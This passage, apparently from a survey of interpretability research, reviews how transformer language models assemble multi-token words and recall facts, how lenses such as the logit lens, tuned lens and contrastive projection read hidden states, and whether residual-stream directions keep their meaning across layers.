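Three attention heads account for most of the effect, and their outputs point only slightly towards the full word's embedding, with an average cosine of 0.053. The same swap in ordinary phrases such as "the cat" and "a cat" had about an eighth of the effect, so the second layer's attention matters much more for joining word fragments than for relating separate words.

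Busigin and Pinter dispute that the MLP looks up a stored word. When they multiplied its output by factors from 0 to 4, the similarity rose and fell smoothly, peaking at the normal strength. They take this to rule out a discrete lookup. The evidence seems weaker than that, because turning down the output would weaken a retrieved vector just as smoothly as a composed one.

Words split into more pieces need a few more layers. For two-piece words, the vector at the last piece contained most of the necessary information by layer 2 (counting from zero), and for six-piece words by layer 6. The middle pieces help pass information along. Corrupting the vectors at all the middle positions of five-piece words reduced the similarity at the last piece by up to 21%.

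Busigin and Pinter found the same division of labour in twelve models from eight families. Models that encode position by rotation, like Llama, needed one to five layers, while those with learned position vectors, like GPT-2, needed five to ten. The researchers suspect that rotation makes it easier for an attention head to find the previous token, but they have not tested this. Their method requires a single-token version of each word, so it cannot show whether rare words and names are assembled in the same way.

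### How facts get added

A model that has identified Diana still needs facts about her. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) traces how GPT-2 XL and the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J complete sentences such as "Beats Music is owned by", where the answer is Apple. For each model, the study used about 1,200 sentences that the model completed correctly.

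The researchers applied the logit lens to the vector at the last token of the subject and took the 50 highest-scoring tokens. For the pianist Ferruccio Busoni, these included "music", "piano" and "composition". They then measured what share of the 50 appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject, leaving out common words. This share rose through the layers to nearly 50%, and in the middle and upper layers it was much higher at the subject's last token than at other positions.

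To find the source of these associations, Geva and colleagues set the outputs of ten consecutive sublayers of one type to zero at that position. Removing the early MLP outputs reduced the share at layer 40 of GPT-2 XL's 48 layers by about 88%, while removing attention outputs reduced it by less than 30%. Earlier work had located factual knowledge mainly in the middle MLPs, and this result extended that finding to the early ones. The rise from layer to layer may partly reflect the logit lens, which is less accurate far from the output. The comparison at layer 40 is less affected because it uses the same lens in both cases.

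Most of what the MLPs add is irrelevant to the sentence. The words "is owned by" come after "Music", so the model adds facts about the company at "Music" without information about which one the sentence requires. The model selects the relevant fact at the last position, "by". Attention there first collects information from the words that express the relation and then, in the middle and upper layers, from the subject. Blocking attention to the subject in those layers reduced the probability of the right answer by up to 60%.

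In 68% of the sentences, at least one attention sublayer in GPT-2 XL produced an output at the last position whose top token was the answer. The MLPs did so in 31%. When attention produced the answer, the answer ranked only about 1,000th on average in the subject's own vector, so the heads pick out one association from many. Some heads also seem to store facts, since in 30% of these cases Geva and colleagues found the link between subject and answer in a head's weights.

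MLPs contribute more to factual recall in some models than in others. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirmed that early MLPs are important in GPT-type models, but found that recall in Qwen-based models depended more on attention than on MLPs.

### What the vector loses

As the vector at a name's last token gains facts, it seems to lose information about the tokens that make up the name. Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues tested this with linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on hidden states. For each layer of Llama-2-7B, they trained one probe to identify the token at the same position as the hidden state and others to identify nearby tokens, including the three before it. They trained the probes on general text and tested them on 5,063 factual prompts, such as "Mount Passel is in Antarctica".

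At the last token of a name, the probes' accuracy dropped sharply in the early layers, for both the current token and the ones before it. In "Star Wars", for instance, it becomes hard to identify either "Star" or "Wars" from the vector at "Wars". Feucht and colleagues call this token erasure, and they also found it in multi-token words and in Llama-3-8B. Single-token names did not show it, and the probes could identify the preceding token from their vectors almost every time. This contrast suggests that erasure is related to combining several tokens into one unit.

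If so, erasure should reveal which sequences a model treats as units. The researchers built a score that is high when the tokens inside a sequence become harder to identify between layers 1 and 9 while the tokens outside it do not. In 500 Wikipedia articles, the score picked out about 1,800 sequences for Llama-2-7B, of which 45% were multi-token words or names. But it found fewer than 2% of all such words in the articles, and for Llama-3-8B only 5% of the sequences it picked out were words or names. Erasure is therefore clear on average but does not reliably identify individual words.

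Information does not fade from the residual stream by itself, so a later sublayer may have subtracted it, or new information may have obscured it. The information could also remain in a form that the probes miss. Each layer had its own probes, so a format change common to all tokens would not have caused them to miss it, but a change specific to the ends of names might have. A more powerful method than a linear probe might also recover the whole input.

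The vector for a single-token word can also move away from its initial embedding. In *Probing the Embedding Space of Transformers via Minimal Token Perturbations*, Conti, Astruc and colleagues (2025) followed the word "ashamed" through a version of BERT trained to classify film reviews. BERT is an older model in which tokens can attend to context on both sides. Through layer 9 of 12, the vector remained closest to the word's own embedding. In the last three layers, it was closest to the embedding of a marker for the end of the text. This is a single example, and the training on reviews may have affected the last layers.

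### What survives

Even if the vector at "Wales" loses the tokens of Diana's name, attention can still go back to the vectors at the earlier positions. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd et al., 2025) found that models copy text in two ways. Suppose a model is repeating a phrase that contains "the windowpane", split into "window", "p" and "ane", and has just written "the". Some heads attend to "window" in the earlier occurrence and copy that token. Others attend to "ane", where the model has assembled the word, and copy the word's meaning.

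The researchers disabled each group of heads by replacing its outputs with their average. Without the token-copying heads, Llama-2-7B could no longer repeat random tokens but could still translate words. Without the meaning-copying heads, it got worse at producing translations, synonyms and antonyms but not at literal copying. When they disabled 32 token-copying heads and had the model repeat a sentence, it paraphrased, turning "my comments to his lines" into "my comments on his lines". The two groups' roles were less clearly separated in Pythia-6.9B.

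The information that meaning-copying heads transmit does not seem tied to a language. Feucht and colleagues took these heads' outputs from a prompt for translating "child" from Spanish into Italian and inserted them into a prompt for translating a different word from Japanese into Chinese. The model then wrote the Chinese word for "child".

Form and meaning can also coexist within a single vector. Besides the token subspace, *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces* extracted a subspace for meaning from Llama-2-7B, built from the meaning-copying heads. Analogies such as "Athens" minus "Greece" plus "China" equals "Beijing" came out right 47% of the time on raw hidden states, and 80% of the time on only the part that the meaning-copying heads read. The part that the token-copying heads read worked better for spelling and grammar, such as "coding" minus "code" plus "dance" equals "dancing".

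Each extraction combined 80 heads and used all 4,096 dimensions, but keeping only the 256 strongest didn't make the results worse. The two subspaces still overlap in what they represent, since plural nouns worked in both. The results also don't contradict token erasure, which concerns words made of several tokens. Words like "code" and "dance" are common, so they are probably single tokens.

These subspaces depend on having already identified the heads. Huang and Hahn (2025), in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, looked for subspaces without deciding in advance what they should contain. Their idea is that some features exclude one another. If the previous token is "the", it can't also be "of". Hidden states should therefore bunch together within a subspace that represents only the previous token, and spread out in one that mixes it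 with something unrelated. The method rotates latent space with a matrix R, cuts it into blocks, and adjusts R to minimize

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{s}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \text{dist}\big(\hat h_n^{(s)},\, \hat h_{n^*}^{(s)}\big)$$

where N is the number of hidden states, $\hat h_n^{(s)}$ is the part of the rotated state $R h_n$ that lies in block s, and $\hat h_{n^*}^{(s)}$ is its nearest neighbour there. If two blocks still share too much information, the method merges them.

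Huang and Hahn tested the result on GPT-2 Small, in places where earlier research had identified what information the model uses. They replaced one block at a time with its value from a text where that information was different, and measured how concentrated the effect was in a single block. On a scale where 0 means the effect is evenly spread and values near 1 mean it is almost all in one block, their blocks averaged 0.71, compared with 0.21 for a random rotation and 0.56 for the best alternative. In models with about 2 billion parameters, they also found separate subspaces for knowledge taken from the context and knowledge stored in the weights.

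## What do intermediate layers show when read as words?

When researchers use a lens to convert a language model's hidden states into words, the later layers usually show candidates for the next token that get closer and closer to the final prediction. Earlier layers often show fragments or unrelated words. How early sensible words appear depends on the model and the lens. A lens shows only what someone can decode from a hidden state, so researchers need a further experiment to find out whether the model uses that information.

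### The logit lens

The logit lens dates from 2020 and is the simplest of these methods. It applies the final normalization and the unembedding U to an earlier hidden state:

$$\text{LogitLens}(h_l) = U\,\text{Norm}(h_l)$$

Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, explain what this leaves out. The final hidden state is $h_l$ plus everything that later layers add, so the model's actual scores are

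$$U\,\text{Norm}\Big(h_l + \sum_{k=l}^{L-1}(a_k + m_k)\Big)$$

The logit lens sets the sum to zero. It shows what the model would predict if all the remaining layers added nothing.

Suppose the residual stream has two dimensions and the vocabulary has two tokens, A with direction (1, 0) and B with direction (0, 1). Without normalization, the first coordinate of the hidden state is A's score and the second is B's. The hidden state starts at (1, 0), the first layer adds (0, 2), and the second adds (−0.5, 0.5).

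| Stage | Hidden state | Score of B minus score of A | Probability of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (1, 0) | −1 | 0.27 |
| After layer 1 | (1, 2) | 1 | 0.73 |
| After layer 2 | (0.5, 2.5) | 2 | 0.88 |

The lens shows A as the top guess at first, then B, then B with a higher probability. Similarly, in GPT-2, the top guess in the middle layers is often a word of roughly the right kind. In a passage containing "GPT-3, an autoregressive language model", the top guess after "aut" was "oreceptor" in earlier layers and "oregressive" in later ones.

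The logit lens assumes that a direction represents the same token at layer l as it does after the last layer. Training does not require this, because the model applies the unembedding only after the last layer, but residual connections make the assumption more plausible.

### Where the logit lens fails

The assumption works badly in some models. Belrose and colleagues found no interpretable predictions before layer 21 of GPT-Neo-2.7B, which has 32 layers, even with a version of the lens that keeps the model's last layer. In BLOOM-560M and OPT-125M, the top token in more than half the layers was often the input token. At "bank", the top token would then be "bank", which is not a plausible next word. This can happen when a model uses the same vectors for its embeddings and its token directions. In the toy example, if A is the input token, the hidden state of such a model starts out pointing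 exactly at A.

The lens can also favour certain tokens regardless of the text. To measure this bias, Belrose and colleagues averaged the lens's probabilities over many texts and compared them with the averages of the model's final predictions. In most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, these averages differed by 4 to 5 bits of KL divergence, a measure that is zero when two distributions are identical. For comparison, the final predictions of two Pythia models, one 75 times the size of the other, differed by only 0.0068 bits. A token can therefore gain probability from one layer to the next because the lens's bias has shrunk, even if the model has extracted no new information from the text.

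Researchers still use the logit lens because it needs no training and often works well enough. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) uses it to study what models compute while they process meaningless filler tokens, but calls it coarse and unreliable in early layers.

### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues designed the tuned lens to fix these problems. Later layers may add something that is far from zero on average, so they replaced the missing sum with a learned constant vector $b_l$. Directions may also change their meaning between layers, so they added a learned matrix $M_l$ that translates from the format of layer l to the format of the last layer:

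$$\text{TunedLens}_l(h_l) = \text{LogitLens}(M_l h_l + b_l)$$

The model itself stays fixed. Training adjusts $M_l$ and $b_l$ to minimize

$$\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\text{KL}}(p_{\text{final}} \,\|\, p_l)\big]$$

where $p_{\text{final}}$ is the model's own final prediction, $p_l$ is the lens's prediction at layer l, and $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the KL divergence. The target is what the model will predict, which may differ from the word that actually comes next in the text. This gives the lens no incentive to learn facts about language that the model itself has not learned.

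Training starts from the logit lens, with $M_l$ equal to the identity matrix. It takes 250 steps and about 65 million tokens, and a full set of lenses took less than an hour to train on eight GPUs. Each matrix has d × d entries, or about 17 million for a model the size of LLaMA-7B. A separate unembedding for every layer would have about 131 million entries per layer, and Belrose and colleagues found that such unembeddings needed more training and often gave worse predictions.

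The tuned lens predicted text consistently better than the logit lens, had much less bias, and produced readable predictions for GPT-Neo and BLOOM. It also keeps working after some changes to the model. A lens trained on LLaMA-13B worked nearly as well on its chat version, Vicuna-13B, as one trained on Vicuna itself.

However, the tuned lens has a weakness of its own because it is trained to match the model's final output. Suppose the two layers in the toy example add the same vectors for every text. The lens for the embedding can then learn to add their sum, (−0.5, 2.5), which turns (1, 0) into (0.5, 2.5). It gives B a probability of 0.88 before either layer has run. This matches the model's output exactly, but the hidden state at that stage still points at A.

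A tuned lens can skip intermediate steps in the same way. To complete "The capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands is", a model might first work out "France" and then "Paris". Because the lens is trained to match the model's output, its training favors showing "Paris" over "France" as soon as anything in the hidden state predicts "Paris". Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, found that the tuned lens tended to skip ahead on prompts with unstated intermediate steps. They considered it less useful for inspecting such steps than the logit lens or their own Jacobian lens, which measures the average effect of small changes to a hidden state on the model's outputs.

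This matters for studies that use the tuned lens to look for intermediate steps. *Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026) trains a tuned lens for each of three recent models and uses them to search for the "bridge entity" in two-step questions (France in the example above). Finding the bridge entity is informative, but it may still be there even if the lens doesn't find it.

For other purposes, researchers want to forecast the output. Belrose and colleagues tracked the tuned lens's probabilities for each answer to multiple-choice questions through the layers of Pythia-12B. They used these probabilities to detect prompts containing an injected instruction to give a wrong answer, almost perfectly on five of nine tasks. But a method that measured how unusual the middle-layer hidden state was, without converting it into words, did just as well on those five tasks and better on two of the others.

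### Subtracting one prompt from another

Another problem with the logit lens is that it can show the same common words for very different texts. In *Contrastive Projection*, Tuomi (2026) gives an example from Phi-2, a model with 2.7 billion parameters. Phi-2 continues "The hot dog was" with "too spicy for the child" and "The cold dog was" with "shivering in the snow". Yet at intermediate layers, the logit lens shows words like "not", "made" and "more" for both.

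Contrastive projection subtracts one hidden state from the other before applying the unembedding:

$$\Delta\text{scores}_l = U\,(h_l^{\text{hot}} - h_l^{\text{cold}})$$

Subtracting one hidden state from the other removes what they have in common. From layer 8 on, the highest-scoring tokens included "fried", "crispy" and "delicious". The lowest-scoring tokens, which were more strongly associated with the cold-dog prompt, came to include "grooming" and "breeds". The method needs no training, and the subtraction is not new. Researchers also use it to make steering vectors, which they add to hidden states to change a model's behaviour.

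The result depends heavily on how well the prompts match. In Phi-2, the vector at the first token is about twenty times as long as the others, so even a trivial difference there can outweigh the differences at other tokens. When Tuomi changed "The" to "the" in only the cold-dog prompt, the highest-ranked food word at layer 20 fell from rank 3 to rank 12. The prompts should also have the same token at the point where the researcher compares them. In a comparison between reading a novel and watching a lecture, words like "novels" and "literary" appeared by layer 4 when both sentences ended in "dull", but when one ended in "boring", word endings such as "ers" and "ly" dominated until the last few layers.

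Comparing two prompts with the same predicted next token can reveal information that the model may need later. For example, the model predicts "is" after both "The capital of Japan" and "The currency of Japan", so subtracting one prompt's representation at "Japan" from the other's cancels out that prediction. The difference shows words like "location" and "capitals" on one side and "currencies" on the other. One token later, at "is", the difference shows the answers, with "Tokyo" and other capitals on one side and "yen" and other currencies on the other.

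These examples are the most illustrative of several hundred readings, and Tuomi judged by eye whether the tokens made sense. With a vocabulary of 50,000, some tokens will line up fairly well with any vector by chance. Tuomi therefore calculates how large the squared cosine between the difference vector and a token direction must be to stand out:

$$f^* = \frac{2\ln(2v)}{d + 2\ln(2v)}$$

where v is the size of the vocabulary. For Phi-2 this is 0.89%. At "dog" in layer 5, "fried" topped the list with only 0.6%. A token's score depends on the length of its direction as well as the angle, so a token can rank first without being strongly aligned with the hidden state.

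### The same distinction in different words

Tuomi also tested whether the particular tokens mean anything, using five Pythia-410M networks that had the same architecture, tokenizer and training data and differed only in their random starting weights. Each network processed four pairs of prompts, about a wonderful or terrible film, hot or cold metal, tomorrow or yesterday, and growing up in Paris or Tokyo.

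Tuomi concludes that the networks share the same distinction but that each expresses it through its own tokens. On average, two networks' top-ten lists had only one or two tokens in common (8% of all the tokens on the two lists). For the wonderful film, one network's list included "capturing" and "relaxation", and another's included "tail" and "tails". Yet in all 20 combinations of network and prompt pair, the difference vector scored words chosen to represent the concept higher than words for its opposite.

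Some of the variation may be noise. By Tuomi's formula, the threshold for these 1,024-dimensional networks is about 2.2%, and the seed comparison did not check the tokens against it. The lists were also more similar across networks where the words made sense. For the Paris prompt, all five included "Alger", along with "France", "Québec" or "Belgium". Whether or not the variation is noise, "tail" at the top of a list is no evidence that the network represents anything about tails. It is safer to choose words for the concept in advance and check whether their scores rise together.

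### Does the model use what a lens finds?

A lens or a probe can find information that the rest of the model does not use. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) calls decodability "a property of a reader", where the reader is the method that extracts the information. *PatchLens* (2026) points out that a token that ranks first at layer 10 may be overwritten later, and that information the model does rely on may never rank first.

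To find out what the model uses, researchers change the hidden state and run the remaining layers. One approach is ablation, which removes the information. If a probe finds it along a direction w, the simplest version is

$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{h \cdot w}{\|w\|^2}\, w$$

Belrose and colleagues set the component along w to its average over many texts instead of zero, because it may never normally be zero. The other approach, activation patching, can swap in all or part of a hidden state from another text. An effect counts as evidence only if it is larger than the effect of a comparable random change.

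Tuomi used patching to follow the meaning of "hot dog" through Phi-2, replacing the hidden state at a single position with the one from the "cold dog" prompt.

| Position replaced | Layer | Probability of food words | Continuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.16 | "too spicy for the child" |
| "dog" | 2 | 0.00 | "panting heavily" |
| "dog" | 20 | 0.13 | "too spicy for the little girl" |
| "was" | 2 | 0.16 | "more expensive than the hamburger" |
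| "was" | 20 | 0.00 | "shivering in the cold weather" |

At layer 2, the prediction depends on the information at "dog". By layer 20, attention has copied that information to "was", and replacing the hidden state at "dog" barely changes the prediction. Contrastive projection still yields food words at "dog" in layer 20, so the information is decodable there even though this prediction no longer depends on it.

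A second experiment separated different kinds of information at the same position. Tuomi used other nouns to build directions for being edible, being a pet and being hot, and found that the difference between the two prompts' states had a large component along each. Tuomi then moved the cold-dog state at layer 20 towards the hot-dog state along these directions, and measured what share of the probability of food and animal words went to food. Adding the full difference raised this share from 0 to 1. Changing only the edible component raised it to 0.03, and changing only the pet component raised it to 0.01, but changing both raised it to 0.98. Changing the temperature component had no effect, although it was about 70% as large as the edible one and the lens showed it clearly, as "steam", "boiling" and "hotter". The model might still use temperature for some other prediction, because an experiment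 like this can only show whether the model uses information for a particular behaviour.

An intervention can change the output even if later layers don't use it, because the residual stream carries any change directly to the output. In the toy example, adding (0, 1) after the first layer raises B's final score by 1 even if the second layer doesn't respond to the change. Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and name it, and their lens showed "Soccer" just before the answer. When they replaced the soccer component of the hidden states with a rugby one, the model answered "Rugby". This confirms that the component affects the answer, but not that the model reasons with it. A more demanding test would change "France" to "Japan" in the Eiffel Tower example and check whether the answer becomes "Tokyo". Patching at "dog" also avoids the problem, because a change there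 can affect the prediction at "was" only if attention carries it there.

Researchers can test a whole lens in a similar way. At layer 18 of Pythia-410M, Belrose and colleagues searched for the directions whose removal changed the tuned lens's output most, then removed each one from the model. Directions with larger effects on the lens also tended to have larger effects on the model (rank correlation 0.89), and none had a large effect on the lens but a small one on the model. So the tuned lens relies on much the same information as the model, at least at that layer. But the test does not establish that any particular word the lens shows was a step in the model's computation.

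Several recent studies decoded information from a model but could not show that the model used it. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) examined networks that solve Sudoku, mazes and visual puzzles. Linear probes could decode many facts about the puzzles, but removing the probes' directions either had little effect or had about as much effect as removing random ones. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) trained a probe to detect when a model carries an error forward in its written reasoning. Pushing hidden states along the probe's direction had no meaningful effect at any layer once the paper separated different types of examples. Averaging those types together had made the rate of such errors appear to rise from 5.3% to 30.3%.

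Such results do not prove that the models ignore the information. Barez and colleagues note that a model may have a second copy of what researchers remove, or reach the same answer in another way. The removal may also be incomplete or damage something else.

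## Does a direction mean the same thing at every layer?

The transformer architecture doesn't guarantee that a direction keeps its meaning from one layer to the next, and hidden states change a great deal with depth. But the direction a single MLP neuron adds to the residual stream seems to mean roughly the same thing at most layers, at least in the one Llama model where researchers have tested this directly.

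Many methods use one vector at several layers, so they depend on the answer. The logit lens uses the same direction for the token "river" at layer 10 and layer 30. Someone who wants a model to sound more cheerful may compute a steering vector at layer 15 and add it at layers 12 to 20. Reading with a direction w assumes that the dot product $w \cdot h_l$ measures the same property at every layer l. Steering with it assumes that adding w has a similar effect at every layer. Reading can work at a layer where steering has little effect. At layer 20 of Phi-2, for example, food words could still be decoded from the hidden state at "dog", but changing that state barely affected the prediction.

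### What addition guarantees

In *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, John Hewitt argues that calling the residual stream linear is not very useful, whatever it is supposed to be linear in. People often defend both assumptions by saying that it is linear.

Hewitt starts from the fact that a hidden state is a running sum. Suppose someone adds a vector v to the hidden state $h_q$ at layer q. If the later sublayers produced the same outputs as before, every later hidden state $h_l$ would change by exactly v. But those sublayers now receive different inputs, so their outputs change as well:

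$$h'_l - h_l = v + \sum_{k=q}^{l-1} (\Delta a_k + \Delta m_k)$$

The extra terms are not a simple function of v, because MLPs respond nonlinearly, normalization divides by a number that depends on the whole vector, and attention brings in information from other positions. Hewitt thinks the MLPs and normalization matter most.

A single neuron can make a large change to a hidden state have the opposite effect of a small change in the same direction. Suppose one coordinate of a hidden state is 0, and a later layer subtracts twice the amount by which this coordinate exceeds 1. Adding 1 to the coordinate raises its final value to 1. Adding 2 leaves the final value at 0, because the layer subtracts 2, and adding 3 lowers it to −1. Testing only the smallest change would wrongly suggest that larger ones raise the final value further.

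Hewitt also argues that residual connections don't make a network linear in a useful sense. Even without them, each hidden state is a weighted sum of all the layer outputs so far, with a weight of 1 on the latest and 0 on the others. If being such a sum were enough, every network would be linear. The architecture therefore doesn't justify the logit lens or steering vectors, and researchers should judge them by how well they work.

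This seems right, but the comparison with plain networks omits one difference. In a residual network, the change in a later hidden state includes v itself, while in a plain network v survives only if the next layer happens to reproduce it. Later layers can still cancel v or respond to it in unexpected ways, so this guarantees little, but it does give a direction some persistence by default. Hewitt suspects that residual connections make it easier for training to find functions in which additive changes have predictable effects, which would explain why steering often works.

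### Small changes spread almost linearly

How close trained models come to being linear is therefore a matter for experiment. Nettasinghe and Joseph (2026), in *As Language Models Scale, Low-order Linear Depth Dynamics Emerge*, measured how a small push travels through the layers of GPT-2 models. They used ten datasets of texts in two classes, such as toxic and non-toxic comments. At each layer, they took the average hidden state at the last position for each class and used the difference between the two averages as the concept direction $v_l$. They then approximated the effect of one layer by

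$$\delta x_{l+1} \approx A_l\,(\delta x_l + u_l v_l)$$

Here $\delta x_l$ is a small change in the last position's hidden state, $u_l$ is the strength of a push at layer $l$, and $A_l$ is the Jacobian, a matrix that shows how much each output number changes when each input number changes slightly. To stay compact, the approximation keeps only 32 dimensions per layer, compared with 1,280 in GPT-2-large.

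From this they predicted how far a push at each layer would move the final hidden state along the last layer's concept direction. They checked the predictions by making real pushes in the full model, on texts they had not used to build the approximation.

| Model | Mean rank correlation between predicted and measured effects | Mean linear correlation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| GPT-2-medium | 0.81 | 0.74 |
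| GPT-2-large | 0.995 | 0.997 |

Nettasinghe and Joseph also used the predictions to steer GPT-2-large. Setting the strength of the push at each layer according to the predicted effects usually took less energy (the sum of the squared strengths) than pushing equally at every layer, often two to five times less.

Some linearity is expected, because any smooth function is approximately linear over a small enough range, and the pushes in the main experiments had a length of only 0.1. It is more surprising that 32 dimensions were enough and that the predictions carried over to new texts. The evidence that larger models are more predictable comes from three models in one family, and for some datasets the smaller models were already highly predictable.

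A nearly linear response doesn't imply that directions keep their meaning. Rotating a plane by 90 degrees is linear, but it changes every direction. Nettasinghe and Joseph estimated a separate concept direction at every layer, and their matrices $A_l$ can map one direction to another. Their results support steering with a vector fitted to each layer, but they aren't enough to justify using the same vector at every layer.

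### How hidden states drift

Hidden states change only moderately from one layer to the next. In *Transformer Dynamics*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2025) recorded the hidden state at the last position of 1,000 Wikipedia passages before every sublayer of Llama-3.1-8B. They correlated each of its 4,096 coordinates with the same coordinate one sublayer later. The correlations typically exceeded 0.8 even in the earliest layers and rose in later ones. Fernando and Guitchounts consider this unexpected because in theory no single coordinate should be special. But each sublayer adds its output to the existing hidden state, so when that output is comparatively small, a coordinate along any axis will correlate strongly with itself one sublayer later.

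*Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (Lawson, Farnik and colleagues, 2025) compared whole hidden states in six Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. After subtracting each layer's average, they found that hidden states at neighbouring layers were more similar in the larger models.

Moderate changes between neighbouring layers still add up. If the cosine between neighbouring layers were 0.95 and each layer turned the hidden state in a new, unrelated direction, the cosine between the first and last of 32 layers would be only about 0.2. Belrose and colleagues observed this kind of drift in Pythia-12B by comparing the layers' covariance matrices, which measure how much each pair of coordinates varies together across texts. The matrices were less similar the farther apart the layers were. This drift is one reason the tuned lens has a learned matrix for each layer.

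However, covariance can change either because the model represents the same property along a new direction or because it represents different properties. An early hidden state mostly describes the current token, while a later one contains more about the context and the next token. The directions that represent context and the next token therefore gain variance with depth, even if every direction keeps its meaning.

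Following a single concept avoids part of this ambiguity. In the self-published blog post *Causally Active, Not Decorative*, Henry (2026) tracked 17 concepts, such as negation and sentiment, through the layers of 26 models. The direction that separates a concept from its opposite typically rotates as the concept forms and then settles. In 304 of 442 combinations of model and concept, removing the settled direction reduced this separation more than removing the direction at the layer where the separation was clearest. For negation in GPT-2 XL, 31% of the separation remained after the settled direction was removed, compared with 59% after the other was removed. Part of this difference may arise because the settled direction is removed later, which leaves fewer layers to rebuild the concept. The pattern also didn't hold in Google's Gemma models, where removing the settled direction had the larger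 effect in only 44% of cases.

### Matching features across layers

Researchers who don't want to choose the concepts in advance can use a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained to express each hidden state as a sum of a few vectors from a large learned collection. Each vector is meant to be the direction of one feature. Researchers usually train a separate SAE for each layer, so it is hard to tell whether feature 512 at layer 8 corresponds to any feature at layer 9.

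Lawson and colleagues instead trained a single SAE on the hidden states of all layers. It approximates the hidden state at layer l as

$$h_l \approx b + \sum_j z_{j,l}\, d_j$$

where $d_j$ is the direction of feature j, $z_{j,l} \ge 0$ is its strength at layer l, and b is a constant vector. The directions are the same for every layer, and only the strengths vary. In the main experiments, the SAE had 64 times as many features as the hidden state has numbers, but used at most 32 of them for any one hidden state.

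Since sublayers add to the stream without erasing it, Lawson and colleagues expected a feature to switch on at some layer and stay on. They measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over the layers, using the variance of the layer number. A feature active only at layer 7 has a variance of zero. Over 10 million tokens, the average variance for a single feature was 54 to 88% of the variance for all features together, depending on the model, so the typical feature was active at many depths. But a feature's variance for a single token was only about 1 to 10% of its variance over all tokens. The same direction might be active only around layer 6 for one token and only around layer 14 for another.

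This is evidence against each layer having a completely separate code, because the SAE could not then have reused its directions so widely. Lawson and colleagues still regard the short-lived features as a sign of drift, which they call a significant obstacle to finding meaningful variables with SAEs.

The method may cause some of this brevity. The SAE receives standardized hidden states and keeps only the 32 strongest features. In the Pythia models, hidden-state vectors get longer with depth, so a contribution that stays unchanged in the residual stream becomes a smaller share of the total and can drop out of the strongest 32. The SAE's reconstructions are also imperfect. Replacing the real hidden states with them raised prediction loss by 0.40 to 0.57 in the Pythia models and by 1.48 in Gemma 2 2B.

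Lawson and colleagues also tried to correct for drift. For three Pythia models, they used the tuned lens to translate every hidden state into the format of the last layer, then trained new SAEs on the result. Features lasted only modestly longer, and the spread over all tokens fell to between 37 and 41%. This suggests that a change of format isn't the main reason why features are short-lived. However, the translation may not have been ideal, since the tuned lens is trained to match predictions, and its training doesn't reward lining up features that don't affect those predictions.

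A crosscoder approaches the problem from the other side. It computes one strength for each feature from all layers together, and gives the feature a separate vector at each layer:

$$h_l \approx b_l + \sum_j z_j\, d_{j,l}$$

The SAE of Lawson and colleagues gives each feature one direction for all layers and lets its activation vary from layer to layer. A crosscoder instead learns a separate vector $d_{j,l}$ for feature $j$ at each layer $l$, with one activation shared across layers, so it can match a feature across layers even if its direction rotates. The length of $d_{j,l}$ indicates how strong the feature is at layer $l$, and the angle between $d_{j,8}$ and $d_{j,9}$ indicates how far its direction turns from layer 8 to layer 9.

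Lawson and colleagues first tried a similar design, joining the hidden states of all layers into one long vector, but gave it up. Because this design gives each feature one strength for all layers, it can't show at which layer a feature appears for a particular token. They also doubted that a single set of features made sense for all layers, because attention can greatly change what a position contains.

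### Moving a neuron's output to another layer

The work that introduced crosscoders, the tuned lens paper and the study by Lawson and colleagues are often cited as evidence that representations change from layer to layer. Shone and Dunlap (2026) revisited that conclusion in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* by looking at what individual neurons add to the residual stream.

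Neurons suit this question because each one writes along a single line. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) gives the formula for the gated MLPs of Llama-3, Qwen2.5 and Mistral models:

$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_j a_j(x)\, w_j, \qquad a_j(x) = \text{SiLU}(g_j \cdot x)\,(u_j \cdot x)$$

Here x is the normalized hidden state, $g_j$ and $u_j$ are neuron j's input weight vectors, and SiLU is a smooth function similar to ReLU. The vector $w_j$ is fixed after training, and the text determines only the size and sign of the multiple of it that the neuron adds. Hewitt denies that an MLP writes a weighted sum of fixed vectors, but he describes MLPs that normalize their output before adding it to the stream. The models this formula describes do not have that step.

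Shone and Dunlap interpret the output vectors with the Jacobian lens. In one of their examples, neuron 2760 in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes the token "John" both in text about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and in text about the author of the fourth Gospel. Its activation is negative in both cases, so it adds a positive multiple of $-w_j$.

To test whether such a vector depends on its layer, they moved neurons' outputs to other layers. In its simplest form, such a move takes the output out of the stream at layer l and adds it back at layer m:

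$$h_{l+1} \leftarrow h_{l+1} - a_j w_j, \qquad h_{m+1} \leftarrow h_{m+1} + a_j w_j$$

Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, and they describe neurons as writing in an "approximately fixed basis". Without a shared basis, a vector that promotes "John" from layer 28 might promote something unrelated, or nothing, from layer 20.

The architecture explains part of this stability. The residual stream carries whatever a neuron adds straight to the unembedding, so the neuron's direct effect on the vocabulary scores is the same from any layer, apart from the scale of the final normalization. This alone should let a late neuron that pushes directly towards "John" pass the test. The result is more informative about neurons that act mainly through later sublayers, because the meaning of their output depends on how those sublayers respond.

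In Shone and Dunlap's companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), neurons' output vectors steered open-weight models about as well as trained methods did. This is the kind of evidence Hewitt asks for, but it doesn't show that each vector would work equally well at every layer.

### Stable parts in a changing whole

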